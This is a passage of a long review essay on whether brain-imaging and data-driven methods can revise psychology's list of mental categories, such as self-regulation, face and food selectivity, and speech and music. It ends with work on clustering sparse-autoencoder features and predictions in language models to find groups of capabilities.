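Some of the best-known selective responses come from vision research. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* lists regions that respond especially strongly to faces, scenes, bodies or strings of letters. Researchers originally found such regions by choosing a category and looking for a response to it, so they could have missed equally strong responses to other categories. Vul and colleagues (2012) instead grouped voxels by how they responded to pictures, without giving the algorithm any categories, and recovered the familiar ones. This supports those categories more strongly than another contrast between faces and houses would have.

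Watson, Andrews and Hartley (2017) tried to reduce the influence of researchers' choice of pictures in *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*. They described more than 100,000 photographs of scenes by visual properties, such as the orientation of edges and the fineness of detail, and used *k*-means to pick images from across the range of these properties. The resulting groups didn't match the usual types of scene, yet they produced distinct patterns in the parahippocampal place area, a region known for responding to scenes. The region therefore distinguishes groups of images that have no everyday name, so "scene" seems an incomplete description of what it responds to. This doesn't make the unnamed groups mental categories, because they were defined only by similar visual properties.

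More recently, Khosla and colleagues (2022) separated brain responses to photographs into components and found one that was selective for food. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* reports the same selectivity in eight people, using principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation. Photographs of meals often include people, and the food-selective areas lie next to areas that respond to faces and bodies, so the researchers checked whether people in the pictures explained the result. They found the same pattern with pictures of food alone. Leaving out every image with a human face or body barely changed the first two components, though the third became less informative. They also report that Khosla and colleagues replicated the finding in BOLD5000, a separate dataset with about 50 kinds of food, mostly shown without people.

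These checks make it unlikely that the response is really to faces, but they don't establish that it is to food. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues that the response is to objects people routinely pick up and use on themselves, which include many foods and some tools. Three data-driven studies of the same large set of photographs had found selectivity for food and reported none for tools, even though the images included labelled scissors and utensils. One of these studies suggests that it found no selectivity for tools because it examined the underside of the visual cortex, while responses to tools are often most distinctive on the outer side. Further experiments could test the food and graspable-object accounts on soup and scissors, where their predictions differ.

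Whichever name is right, psychologists already had categories for food and for objects that can be grasped. A selective region also may not imply a separate process. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* considers the alternative that faces and scenes occupy different parts of a single space that the brain uses to tell all kinds of objects apart. A face region could then exist even if the brain recognised faces by the same process as other objects.

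### Speech and music

Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015) applied a similar method to hearing, and their result comes closer to settling a question about mental processes. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, a later study from the same group, summarises the approach. The researchers measured responses to 165 natural sounds in thousands of voxels, then approximated each voxel's response as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. Six patterns explained more than 80% of the non-noise variation. One was selective for speech and another for music, although the algorithm had no information about which sounds were speech or music.

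The decomposition can find response patterns that an ordinary contrast would miss. Suppose one pattern is 10 for speech and 0 for music, and another is the reverse. A voxel that weights both patterns at 0.5 responds at 5 to each sound, so subtracting its response to music from its response to speech gives zero. The algorithm can still recover both patterns if other voxels combine them in different proportions.

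Speech and music also differ acoustically from other sounds, which might explain the result without any processing specific to speech or music. The later study therefore compared natural sounds with synthetic ones that matched them on the features of a model of hearing. A voxel that responds only to those features should respond equally to both versions. Many participants had taken part in the earlier experiment, so the researchers could use the six patterns to summarise the new responses. They conclude that the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and the areas beyond it carry out different computations. The model's features therefore can't explain the responses of the whole auditory cortex.

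*Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* provides good evidence against large regions devoted to speech or music, but much weaker evidence against separate responses that overlap within a region, which is what the decomposition found. The researchers recorded from electrodes in 18 patients and found that most regions responded to both speech and music. In the left inferior parietal lobule, for instance, only one of seven patients had a speech-selective response in the high-frequency activity. But the researchers counted a patient's region as selective only if all of its recording channels were selective for the same kind of sound, so a region with one channel selective for speech and another for music counted as shared.

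If the speech and music components hold up, they are evidence that the brain processes music at least partly separately from speech. That would matter to a theory of hearing, but people already distinguished music from speech, so the result counts as a selective response rather than a new mental category.

### Self-regulation

The strongest case for dropping a construct comes from behavioural data on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour to reach long-term goals. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people recruited online 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires. These covered impulsivity and other constructs linked to self-regulation, as well as unrelated abilities and personality. The researchers point out that a battery restricted to one construct is a weak test of that construct.

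The battery yielded 193 scores, 129 from tasks and 64 from questionnaires. Tasks and questionnaires that supposedly measured the same thing were barely correlated, and neither set of scores could predict the other. Measurement error explains part of this. When 150 participants repeated the battery, the average reliability was 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks. Even if a task and a questionnaire measured the same trait, errors of this size would limit their correlation to about √(0.80 × 0.45), or 0.60. The observed correlations were well below that, so error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

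Eisenberg and colleagues analysed questionnaires and tasks separately and found 12 factors for questionnaires and 5 for tasks. One task factor covered only choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Three others corresponded to parts of a standard model of quick decisions: how fast a person gathers evidence, how much evidence they want before responding, and how long they take to see the item and press the button. The last covered slower tasks that reward a strategy, including tests of working memory and general intelligence.

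Neither response inhibition nor working memory had its own factor. Response inhibition is usually measured by stop-signal reaction time, an estimate of how long people need to cancel an action they have begun. This measure fell on the same factor as measures of the time people take to see a stimulus and press a button. Eisenberg and colleagues think that without those other measures, they would probably have found a separate factor and called it response inhibition. Whether a construct appears in the results can therefore depend on which other measures the researchers include. The absence of a working memory factor is less informative, because a construct may instead appear as a cluster of scores. Working memory scores did appear within two clusters, though these were moderately sensitive to small changes in the analysis.

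The researchers also tested whether the factors predicted people's self-reported drinking, smoking, mental health, income and other life outcomes. They fitted the predictions to some participants and tested them on others. On average, questionnaire factors explained 10% of the variation in these outcomes and task factors explained 1%. The better result for questionnaires may be partly circular, since people may call themselves impulsive because they drink heavily. Emotional control alone was enough to predict mental health, whereas binge drinking was related to four factors, including sensitivity to reward and social risk-taking.

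Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that psychologists should stop treating self-regulation as one coherent construct. They suggest that the word is a label for many situations that have little in common except a conflict between a desire and a goal. However, some questionnaire scores did form a sensible group for self-control, combining impulsivity with attitudes to long-term goals. The case against a single ability underlying both tasks and questionnaires is therefore stronger than the case against every narrower version of self-regulation.

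Their evidence also concerns differences between people rather than processes within each person. If everyone were equally good at inhibiting responses, scores on two inhibition tasks would not correlate across people, even if both tasks depended on the same process. Brain scans could help by showing whether a person's brain activity is similar in both tasks.

The same laboratory has collected suitable scans. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data* (Bissett, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 103 people who did nine of the tasks in a scanner, including the Stroop task, task switching and two stop-signal tasks. A search algorithm had picked the tasks that best reproduced the results of the whole behavioural battery. Participants also answered 40 questionnaire items while being scanned, so researchers could compare brain activity during the tasks and the questionnaires,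 the two kinds of measure that failed to correlate. By July 2024, only one paper had used the scans. It examined how to account for response times in fMRI analysis and did not test whether self-regulation is a single construct.

### How often has the list changed?

None of these studies has clearly led psychologists to split, merge, add or drop a construct. They don't cover the whole field, but they were designed to test categories or find new ones, so they should lead to revisions more often than ordinary imaging research does.

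Researchers still use the constructs that did badly. Fourteen years after Poldrack and Lenartowicz questioned the labels "response inhibition" and "task switching", Bissett, Poldrack and colleagues list both among the processes that make up self-regulation, calling the second "set shifting". They also keep the term "self-regulation", though they treat it as a varied collection of processes that may be related. A 2026 study of German primary-school children, also called *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation*, still assumes a hierarchy in which basic executive functions support more complex skills such as planning. It acknowledges that researchers have no common definition and that measures with the same name can capture different things.

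According to the notes for Poldrack's interview on Brain Inspired, the everyday list of mental categories has changed little since early Greek philosophy, and especially since William James wrote about attention and consciousness in the nineteenth century. The list was stable long before brain imaging, so the lack of revisions is not necessarily a failure of brain data in particular. Self-regulation also remains on the list, even though a large behavioural study gave psychologists a direct reason to abandon it as a single construct.

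Data seems better able to change the links between tasks and constructs. Psychologists often measure willingness to take risks with the angling risk task, in which players decide how long to keep fishing for rewards at the risk of losing them. Eisenberg and colleagues found that scores on this task grouped with working memory and decision-making and were unrelated to self-reported risk-taking. This would be a reason to change a *measured-by* relation in the Cognitive Atlas but keep "risk-taking" as a concept.

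## Can brain data settle which mental categories are right?

Psychologists may have kept their categories because the evidence against them is still weak, or because no amount of brain data can settle which categories are right. Philosophers have offered several arguments for the second view. Most of them show only that brain data cannot settle the question alone, so the data could still be relevant.

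According to Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, neuroscientists doing this research usually assume that categories such as memory and attention are real kinds, that they explain behaviour, and that neural activity realises them. If so, a category that matches nothing in the brain is a mistake. Critics usually argue either that a real category need not match a particular part of the brain, or that no one could identify the matching part without already relying on the category.

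### Regions with many uses

In *Mining the Brain for a New Taxonomy of the Mind* (2015), Michael Anderson expects an evolved brain to reuse the same parts for different purposes, unlike a machine whose designer gave each part one job. This would explain why regions such as the insula are active in so many tasks. He concludes that neuroscientists should stop looking for the region that performs memory or attention.

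*Cognitive ontology in flux* (Hutto, Peeters and Segundo-Ortin, 2017) describes the alternative Anderson proposes in *After Phrenology* (2014). Researchers measure activity across the whole brain during each task, treat it as a long list of numbers and reduce the list to a few dimensions, which gives each task a "fingerprint". They then look for psychological factors that explain why the fingerprints differ. The resulting ontology gives each region a profile of how strongly it responds to each factor, instead of a single label.

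The argument from reuse refutes the idea that each mental category has its own region, but not the categories themselves, because a category could correspond to a pattern across many regions, none of them selective. Suppose a region is active in 60% of memory tasks and 40% of attention tasks. If the odds were even beforehand, seeing it active raises the odds of memory to only 1.5 to 1, and seeing it inactive lowers them by the same factor. With 100 such regions, each independent of the others, 60 active and 40 inactive would give odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of memory. Real regions rise and fall together, so the gain would be much smaller. Still, combining weak evidence from many regions is how a classifier can recognise tasks from brain images when hardly any region is selective.

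Anderson stresses that patterns of brain activity can differ between tasks without any region or network being selective. So to replace the old categories, he needs evidence that his factors describe those patterns better.

McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, argue that Anderson's approach is bound to mistake abstract quantities for real psychological entities. These quantities come from methods that reduce many measurements to a few dimensions. In the invented table of four tasks, for example, the main dimension could have reflected thinking about quantity or just seeing numerals.

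The objection holds against anyone who infers a mental process directly from a factor. It is weaker against someone who treats the factor as a hypothesis and tests it on a new task, such as an arithmetic word problem. "Bound to" is therefore too strong, though few studies that derived factors from brain images have run such a test.

### A chip whose workings are known

Nobody knows the correct ontology of the brain, so it is hard to tell when a method has found it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to a computer chip whose workings they already knew. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor without noise.

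In one analysis they removed transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were essential to Donkey Kong but not to the other two games. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might call these "Donkey Kong transistors" because removing any one of them stops only that game from starting. The label would be wrong about their function, because they belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, which any program can use.

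Jonas and Kording also reduced the recordings to a few components, much as neuroscientists do with brain images. Some components tracked signals that matter in the chip, including its clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. The analysis therefore found real structure, but it did not recover the chip's organisation into registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a part that decodes instructions.

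More varied programs might have helped, but better recordings would not, because these were already perfect. With three games and two possible outcomes for each, removing a transistor can produce only eight (2³) patterns of failure, so this test could not sort the transistors into more than eight groups. A general-purpose chip is also an unusually hard case because its behaviour depends on the program in memory, while brains may tie their parts more closely to particular kinds of behaviour. The result is a reason to be cautious about naming parts after tasks, and good evidence that a method can find real signals and still miss the organisation. It doesn't prove that the same methods must fail on brains.

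### Functions that depend on context

Klein thinks a brain region can have specific functions as long as researchers specify the context for each. His example is a piston in a diesel truck, which normally compresses fuel and air and passes the power to the crankshaft. When the driver uses the engine brake, the same piston takes power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. Both descriptions are informative, but a description general enough to cover both would also apply to every other part under the bonnet.

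For a brain region, the context is the network of regions it is working with at the time. Klein's version of reverse inference runs as follows:

1. In context C, region R performs function F.
2. Region R is active in a new task.
3. The new task is a case of context C.
4. So region R is performing function F in the new task.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Poldrack and Yarkoni allow for limited inferences of this kind. For instance, they suggest that if people are known to be reading, a pattern of activity might imply that they are decoding spelling. The third premise is the difficult one, because researchers disagree about which tasks share a context. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues compared viewing faces with viewing houses and interpreted the difference in activity as evidence for a specialised face module. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but thought that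 both kinds of picture engage one recognition process to different degrees. Each interpretation depends on whether recognising a face and recognising a house are the same kind of task, which is what the scan was supposed to help decide.

Klein replies that assumptions about tasks are testable. If two tasks that psychologists class together engage different networks, that is a reason to reconsider the classification. He also gives a case where the data suggest merging two categories. Moral decisions engage a fairly stable set of regions, which are also active when people imagine themselves in someone else's position. Klein concludes that moral reasoning is a special case of this more general ability, and that different moral dilemmas make different demands on one network instead of using separate ones. The shared network is a reason to consider the merger but doesn't establish it, because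 people might imagine themselves in another's position as one step of a moral decision and then do something else that the scans don't distinguish.

Moving from regions to networks doesn't remove the original problem, because networks also have many uses. Hutto and colleagues discuss a network that includes the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Many researchers link this network to "mindreading", or working out what other people think and want, but it is also active when people examine their own thoughts, recall information and reason under uncertainty. Klein could define the contexts more narrowly, but only up to a point. If every task were its own context, the third premise would never hold for a new task and nobody could infer anything.

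### The circle between tasks and mechanisms

In *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) argue that this dependence on prior categories is a general feature of the research. They call it the "cycle of kinds". It begins with a question such as whether the stop-signal task and the Simon task measure the same ability. Both may involve inhibiting a response that people have begun to prepare, though Lenartowicz and colleagues classed the Simon task under response selection. Researchers can't observe inhibition separately from the tasks, so they look to the brain. If the two tasks engage the same mechanism, they presumably measure the same ability.

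The researchers then have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. No two brains are identical cell for cell, and even one brain changes from moment to moment, so any claim of sameness ignores some differences. Francken and colleagues give the example of how expectations help people see a noisy image. The brain might suppress signals that match the expectation and pass on only the surprising part, or it might strengthen the expected signals until they are stronger than the alternatives. Both can be described broadly as one mechanism that uses prediction to clean up an image, but a more detailed description would treat them as two mechanisms that do nearly opposite things.

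Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism ends. If the expected image outcompetes others, the losing images could be part of the mechanism or part of its background. Similarly, an electromagnet attracts nothing without a power supply, but most people wouldn't call the power supply part of the magnet. Neuroscientists usually draw the boundary by subtracting a control condition, so the boundary depends on which tasks they choose.

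Francken and colleagues think the brain's causal structure doesn't determine how much detail a description of a mechanism should include or where the mechanism's boundary lies. Both depend on which capacity the researcher wants to explain. Researchers therefore need to know the capacities before they can pick out the mechanisms, even though they turned to mechanisms to find out which capacities there are.

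Gessell (2021) illustrates the risk with a story about a neuroscientist called Hermann, who finds brain areas for Immanuel Kant's faculty of judgment, for the forms of space and time, and eventually for the whole of Kant's psychology. He even discovers that the concepts are connected in ways Kant had missed. This might happen with any vocabulary. If Hermann designs one set of tasks to engage judgment and another to engage the perception of space, the tasks will differ in many ways, and the scans will almost certainly differ too. He could then train a classifier to predict Kant's terms from new scans with good accuracy.

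Daniel Weiskopf (2021) makes a similar point about real classifiers in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*. He argues that they don't solve the problem of reverse inference by themselves, and he worries that they encourage neuroscientists to value prediction over explanation. A classifier's success shows that brain activity differs between two sets of tasks, but not that the researcher has named the difference correctly.

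### Can repeated revision escape the circle?

Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is vicious, because researchers can use what they learn about a mechanism to revise their idea of a capacity, design better tasks for it, and use those tasks to study the mechanism again. In the example of noisy images, one group's experiments with lines and shapes suggested that the brain suppresses what it expects, while another group's work on illusory contours suggested that the brain sharpens what it expects. In 2012 Peter Kok and colleagues used a new task that could distinguish between these two mechanisms. Sounds signalled which striped pattern to expect, and the results favoured sharpening.

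Francken and colleagues compare this process with the history of temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang tells it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early scientists could judge a thermometer only by how hot things felt, yet they ended up with instruments that could correct those feelings. In one of Chang's examples, from the 1840s, Victor Regnault couldn't check any thermometer against the true temperature, so he checked whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when he varied how much air they held. He could therefore reject an instrument without knowing the true temperature.

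Psychologists can run a similar test by checking whether different measures of one construct agree. Eisenberg and colleagues did this for self-regulation and found that the tasks and questionnaires didn't agree. Neuroscientists can check whether a classifier trained on some studies of a construct recognises it in studies with different materials. In both cases the researchers start from an inherited category, but the result can count against it. If Hermann only refined his own tasks, he wouldn't escape the circle, because he would have no test that Kant's categories could fail.

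Francken and colleagues say researchers can stop revising their mental categories when tasks, capacities and mechanisms fit together without being forced. They admit that the result may be only a local optimum, better than any slight variation of it but worse than a scheme nobody has considered. Brain data can reveal a poor fit within the current scheme, but it helps less in choosing between two schemes that each fit well.

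Francken and colleagues conclude that psychologists shouldn't expect brain data to reform the list of mental categories from the bottom up, and should pay as much attention to behaviour as to mechanisms. The first part follows if they are right that the brain doesn't determine its own best description. But someone could answer that the best level of detail is the one that gives the best predictions, which researchers can measure. Francken and colleagues more or less accept this, since they endorse the philosopher Richard Boyd's principle that scientists should split a category when the difference matters for the inferences they want to make. The principle narrows the choice of level, but someone still has to decide which predictions matter.

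### Categories without a single mechanism

The arguments so far all allow that a mental category should match some mechanism, even if that mechanism is hard to identify. Jerry Fodor denied this in *Special Sciences* (1974), using money as his example. Economists have laws about monetary exchange, but people have paid with coins, cheques and strings of shell beads, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A physicist who sorted objects by their physical properties would therefore never find a category for money. Money exists all the same, and economists have no reason to stop using the word.

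Fodor argued that a category is legitimate if it supports reliable generalisations, and that such generalisations can hold for things that work differently inside. So if working memory supported good predictions about behaviour, it would be a legitimate category even if brain scans showed that it involved five unrelated mechanisms.

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, appeared to do arithmetic, but Francken and colleagues point out that he got his answers by watching for tiny movements of the questioner's head. One explanation of why he wasn't calculating is that he had the wrong mechanism. But Fodor's supporters can explain the case without appealing to his internal mechanism. Investigators found Hans out from his behaviour. He failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer, so the generalisations that hold for people who can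 add did not hold for him.

Hans also shows why mechanisms usually matter to a category. Two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour in ordinary conditions usually differ in some other way, such as in their errors, their speed or the effects of injury. Kathleen McDermott and colleagues (2009), whom Francken and colleagues cite, found that recalling a list of words and recalling an event from one's own life activate partly different regions. This is a reason to check whether results from word lists also hold for personal memories, although it doesn't prove that "remembering" is two things. If the results don't hold, Fodor's own standard would favour splitting the category.

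Fodor's argument therefore answers the objection that a construct has no single place or mechanism in the brain, but only if the construct predicts behaviour well. Self-regulation did poorly in a large behavioural study, so nobody can defend it by saying that psychology is independent of neuroscience.

### Different taxonomies for different purposes

If we judge categories by the predictions they support, and people want to predict different things, several taxonomies may be legitimate. Francken and colleagues accept this kind of "principled pluralism". Someone interested in what people see might class the two mechanisms for noisy images together, while someone designing a drug might need to separate them. The brain still limits the options, because a taxonomy that ignores real causal differences will make bad predictions.

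Joseph McCaffrey and Jessey Wright have also argued for pluralism, against the idea that neuroscientists are looking for a single correct cognitive ontology. Pluralists can still hold that categories are more than convenient. *Cognitive Kinds*, the opening chapter of Muhammad Ali Khalidi's book *Cognitive Ontology*, discusses the nineteenth-century philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who both thought scientific classification aims to discover kinds that exist in nature. A pluralist can agree and add that nature contains many overlapping kinds.

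Khalidi gives a reason to expect psychological and neural categories to cut across each other. Neuroscientists often classify states by what is happening inside the brain, but he thinks many psychological categories also depend on a person's surroundings and history. Episodic memory is an example. Two people could have exactly the same brain activity as they picture falling off a boat, even though one fell off a boat as a child and the other only heard a vivid story about it. On the usual definition, only the first is remembering. A brain scan could not tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in what happened years earlier.

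The example shows that brain data alone cannot define every mental category, but it applies only to categories defined partly by a person's history. A neuroscientist could also reply by studying the process of vivid picturing, which the two people share. Khalidi thinks psychology and neuroscience should constrain each other, and that this is more productive than searching for the neural counterpart of each psychological construct.

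Pluralism could become an excuse for never giving up a category, since the category's defenders can always say it serves some other purpose. To prevent this, they would have to name the purpose and show that the category serves it better than its rivals do. Pluralism also shouldn't be confused with the kind of disagreement that produced four definitions of working memory. If two laboratories use one word for different tasks without noticing, they have two taxonomies by accident, not because their purposes differ. Jacqueline Sullivan, whose work Francken and colleagues summarise, argues that researchers in parts of neuroscience don't coordinate their experiments well enough, and that this holds back both explanation and classification.

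Brain data can help researchers choose a taxonomy for some purposes, such as predicting the effects of an injury, but it is much less helpful for choosing the best one for teaching children to read.

### Brains without fixed parts

A pluralist still assumes that the brain has stable functions, even if they can be described in various ways. Hutto and colleagues question whether the functions are stable. Their "Protean Brain Hypothesis" is that brains put neural structures to whatever use the situation requires. A mechanic could list both functions of Klein's piston, but if brains are protean, the list of a region's functions might be endless. To work out what a region does, researchers would have to study the body and the environment as well as the rest of the brain.

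Hutto and colleagues' main example is mindreading. Neuroscientists have looked for the brain network people use to infer others' beliefs and desires, but some philosophers doubt that people make such inferences very often. In conversation, someone may react directly to another person's expression, or be told why that person did something. If so, there may be no mindreading task for the network to perform, and its activity may instead help keep an interaction going. Hutto and colleagues acknowledge that this debate is unresolved.

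They also cite research on movement. A mollusc slowly treading water can escape a predator by suddenly recruiting extra nerve cells into its swimming circuit. Feedback from the body can trigger the release of chemicals that change how such a circuit is connected. The circuit's function at any moment therefore depends partly on events outside the nervous system.

But a biologist can still list the slow circuit, the fast circuit and the trigger that switches between them, even though this list is more complicated than "this circuit controls swimming". In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston defends a general version of this reply. He argues that researchers can identify parts whose contributions vary with context, provided that the variation follows a pattern they can discover. Other philosophers had argued that complex systems can't be divided into functional parts, because the parts depend on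 context, interact constantly and work in networks. Burnston answers that these facts rule out only one way of dividing a system, which he calls atomism.

If brains improvised freely, decoders trained on brain imaging data should fail on new people and new studies. They have had some success with both, which gives some reason to think that brains don't improvise freely. Hutto and colleagues could reply that similar activity need not mean a stable function. The experiments also took place in scanners, where people lie still and follow instructions, and improvisation would be easier to find in ordinary life, where people move around and respond to each other.

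Hutto and colleagues claim only that protean brains are a live possibility, and they don't rule out that some neural structures have dedicated functions. Their argument succeeds as a warning against assuming that every brain region must have a fixed function. But they have not shown that brains lack fixed functions, and their evidence is compatible with an ontology whose entries specify what a region does and when.

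## What groups appear when the internal features of language models are clustered?

Researchers can disable any part of an artificial network to see what stops working, which neuroscientists can rarely do in a healthy human brain. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues did this in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), which predates today's language models. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry activity from one moment to the next, on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as remembering a location or choosing the stronger of two signals. They then clustered the units by how much each one's activity varied within each task. One group was active mainly in tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. When the researchers disabled that group, the network failed those tasks but could still respond towards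 the stimulus.

These groups corresponded to operations, such as reversing a direction, but the tasks differed in little else. They shared the same simple stimuli and responses, and an extra input identified the current task. Text varies in subject and format as well as in the operation needed to continue it. A group of features active on algebraic proofs might correspond to algebra, to mathematical symbols or to deduction. Only a group that corresponds to an operation, such as deduction, would be much use in a list of capabilities, because the others describe the text's subject or format.

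### Features that are active in the same documents

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for groups among the features of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, of which about 41 are active per token on average. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, through the model, took up to 1,024 tokens from each, and split these into blocks of 256. Then they counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block.

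Raw counts would favour features that are active almost everywhere, so the researchers converted them into measures of association. The one that worked best was the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If both features are active in *a* blocks, only the first in *b*, only the second in *c* and neither in *d*, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 60 of them. Then φ = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / 90,000, or about 0.56. Two features that are each active in 900 blocks and share 810 have a φ of 0, because they would share that many by chance.

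Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which treats the features as a network with links of different strengths and tries to divide it by cutting as little total link strength as possible. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. To name the groups, the researchers found which group had the largest share of its features active in each block of text, then checked where those blocks came from using the Pile's source labels for each document.

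These groups follow the kind of document, which combines subject and format. Format may matter more than subject for some of them. For example, one group contains both chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, which have little in common except that people are talking to each other.

The length of the blocks makes this result likely. In 256 tokens, a mathematical text may define a symbol, recall a theorem, substitute a value and state a conclusion. If features for these four operations exist, they will all be active in the same block and look related, even though they do different things. fMRI images also blur operations together, but researchers studying a model can control the amount of blur by changing the block length.

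Li and colleagues also tested whether features that are active together point in similar directions. They clustered the features a second time, by direction alone, and compared the two sets of groups. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The two sets of groups agreed more than shuffled groups did, by 954 standard deviations, and the classifier beat one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. Some agreement is also expected because of how SAEs work. A feature is active when the model's activation points roughly in its direction, so features with similar directions tend to respond to the same text.

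### Features that share a variable

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) group features on a much finer scale and in a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. Many concepts take a range of values, such as days of the week, which form a cycle, or temperatures, which form a line. The researchers found that an SAE usually represents such a concept with many features that each cover part of the range. Some features for years respond to the last digit, so they are active for one year in every ten, while others carry information about the decade.

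Features that cover different parts of a range may seldom be active together. A feature for Monday and one for Tuesday belong to the same concept precisely because they are alternatives. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each feature *i* a value sᵢ of 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and assigns every combination of values a probability:

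P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. The link Jᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* are active together more often than expected from the rest of the features, and negative if they are active together less often than that. Features with strong links of either sign were grouped together, so the features for Monday and Tuesday could end up in the same group even if their link was negative.

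The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which the researchers had already identified by other means. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. These groups follow what the text is about, but each covers a single quantity instead of a whole subject. They resemble dictionary entries more than capabilities, although the group for measurement uncertainty might help a model judge how far to trust a result.

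In a separate comparison of five ways to measure similarity between features, Bhalla and colleagues found that similar direction did not show which features belonged together. This result concerns a finer scale than Li and colleagues' result, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Direction may roughly separate features for code from features for dialogue, but it is too crude to separate features for colours from features for temperature. The comparison covered only three features for each of three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features after training as a workaround, because many SAE features respond to a mixture of things.

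### Predictions that depend on the same parameters

Grouping the model's predictions makes operations easier to find. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model's abilities consist of discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. They looked for quanta by grouping predictions with similar gradients. The gradient of a prediction lists, for each parameter, how much the error on that prediction would change if the parameter changed slightly. Two predictions that use the same internal mechanism should depend on many of the same parameters and therefore have similar gradients.

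Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in the Pythia series had predicted correctly with at least 90% confidence. They computed the gradient for each token, measured the similarity between every pair of gradients, and used spectral clustering to divide the tokens into 400 groups. In most groups, the model was predicting the same token every time. The tokens in such a group could share only an output and not a skill, but the researchers read through the groups and found that the token was usually the right answer for the same reason. Shared output can't explain some other groups. In one, the correct tokens were different numbers, and each continued a numbered sequence by adding one.

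In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) automatically clustered a small Pythia model's predictions, then searched for the SAE features that contributed most to the predictions in each cluster. They found thousands of circuits for behaviours nobody had specified in advance. In a circuit for continuing sequences, one feature detects an earlier item in the list and another promotes the number that comes next. A circuit like this is much better evidence of an operation than a set of similar examples, because it describes how the model could get from the input to the answer.

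The quantization model also has a consequence for how long a list of capabilities would have to be. Michaud and colleagues assume that each prediction depends on one quantum and that some quanta are needed far more often than others. The *k*th most common is needed in a fraction of predictions

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still lacks all the rarer ones, and the shares of these missing quanta add up to an excess error proportional to n^−α. The error of real language models falls with their size in roughly this way, and the researchers measured an α of about 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, doubling the number of quanta would reduce the excess error by only about 6%.

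With that α, the ten most common quanta would account for about 22% of predictions and the thousand most common for about 46%. If the theory is roughly right, a complete list of a language model's skills would have a very long tail, and any list of ten or twenty entries would have to group many distinct skills under each heading.

The evidence for the theory is limited. Michaud and colleagues predicted that the sizes of their groups would fall off with a slope of −1.08 and measured −1.24, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this was a weak test. They also found that performance on most tokens improves gradually as models grow, which could mean that most predictions need several quanta or that skills are not discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls with longer training.

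Another weakness of the theory is that it treats quanta as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. If so, a list of skills would also need to include relations between them, such as the *part-of* relation in the Cognitive Atlas.

### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

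In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) wanted to list the steps in the long chains of reasoning that "thinking models" are trained to write before answering. They grouped sentences, since a prediction of one token is too small a unit to describe how a model solves a problem, and a block of 256 tokens is too large.

They gave each model 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over its tokens. They trained an SAE on these averages with only 5 to 50 features, instead of the usual thousands, and allowed at most three to be active on any sentence. An SAE this small has too few features to represent every word or topic separately, so training favours the few directions that best account for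 the differences between sentences. The SAE in effect clusters the sentences while allowing partial membership, and each sentence's category is its most active feature.

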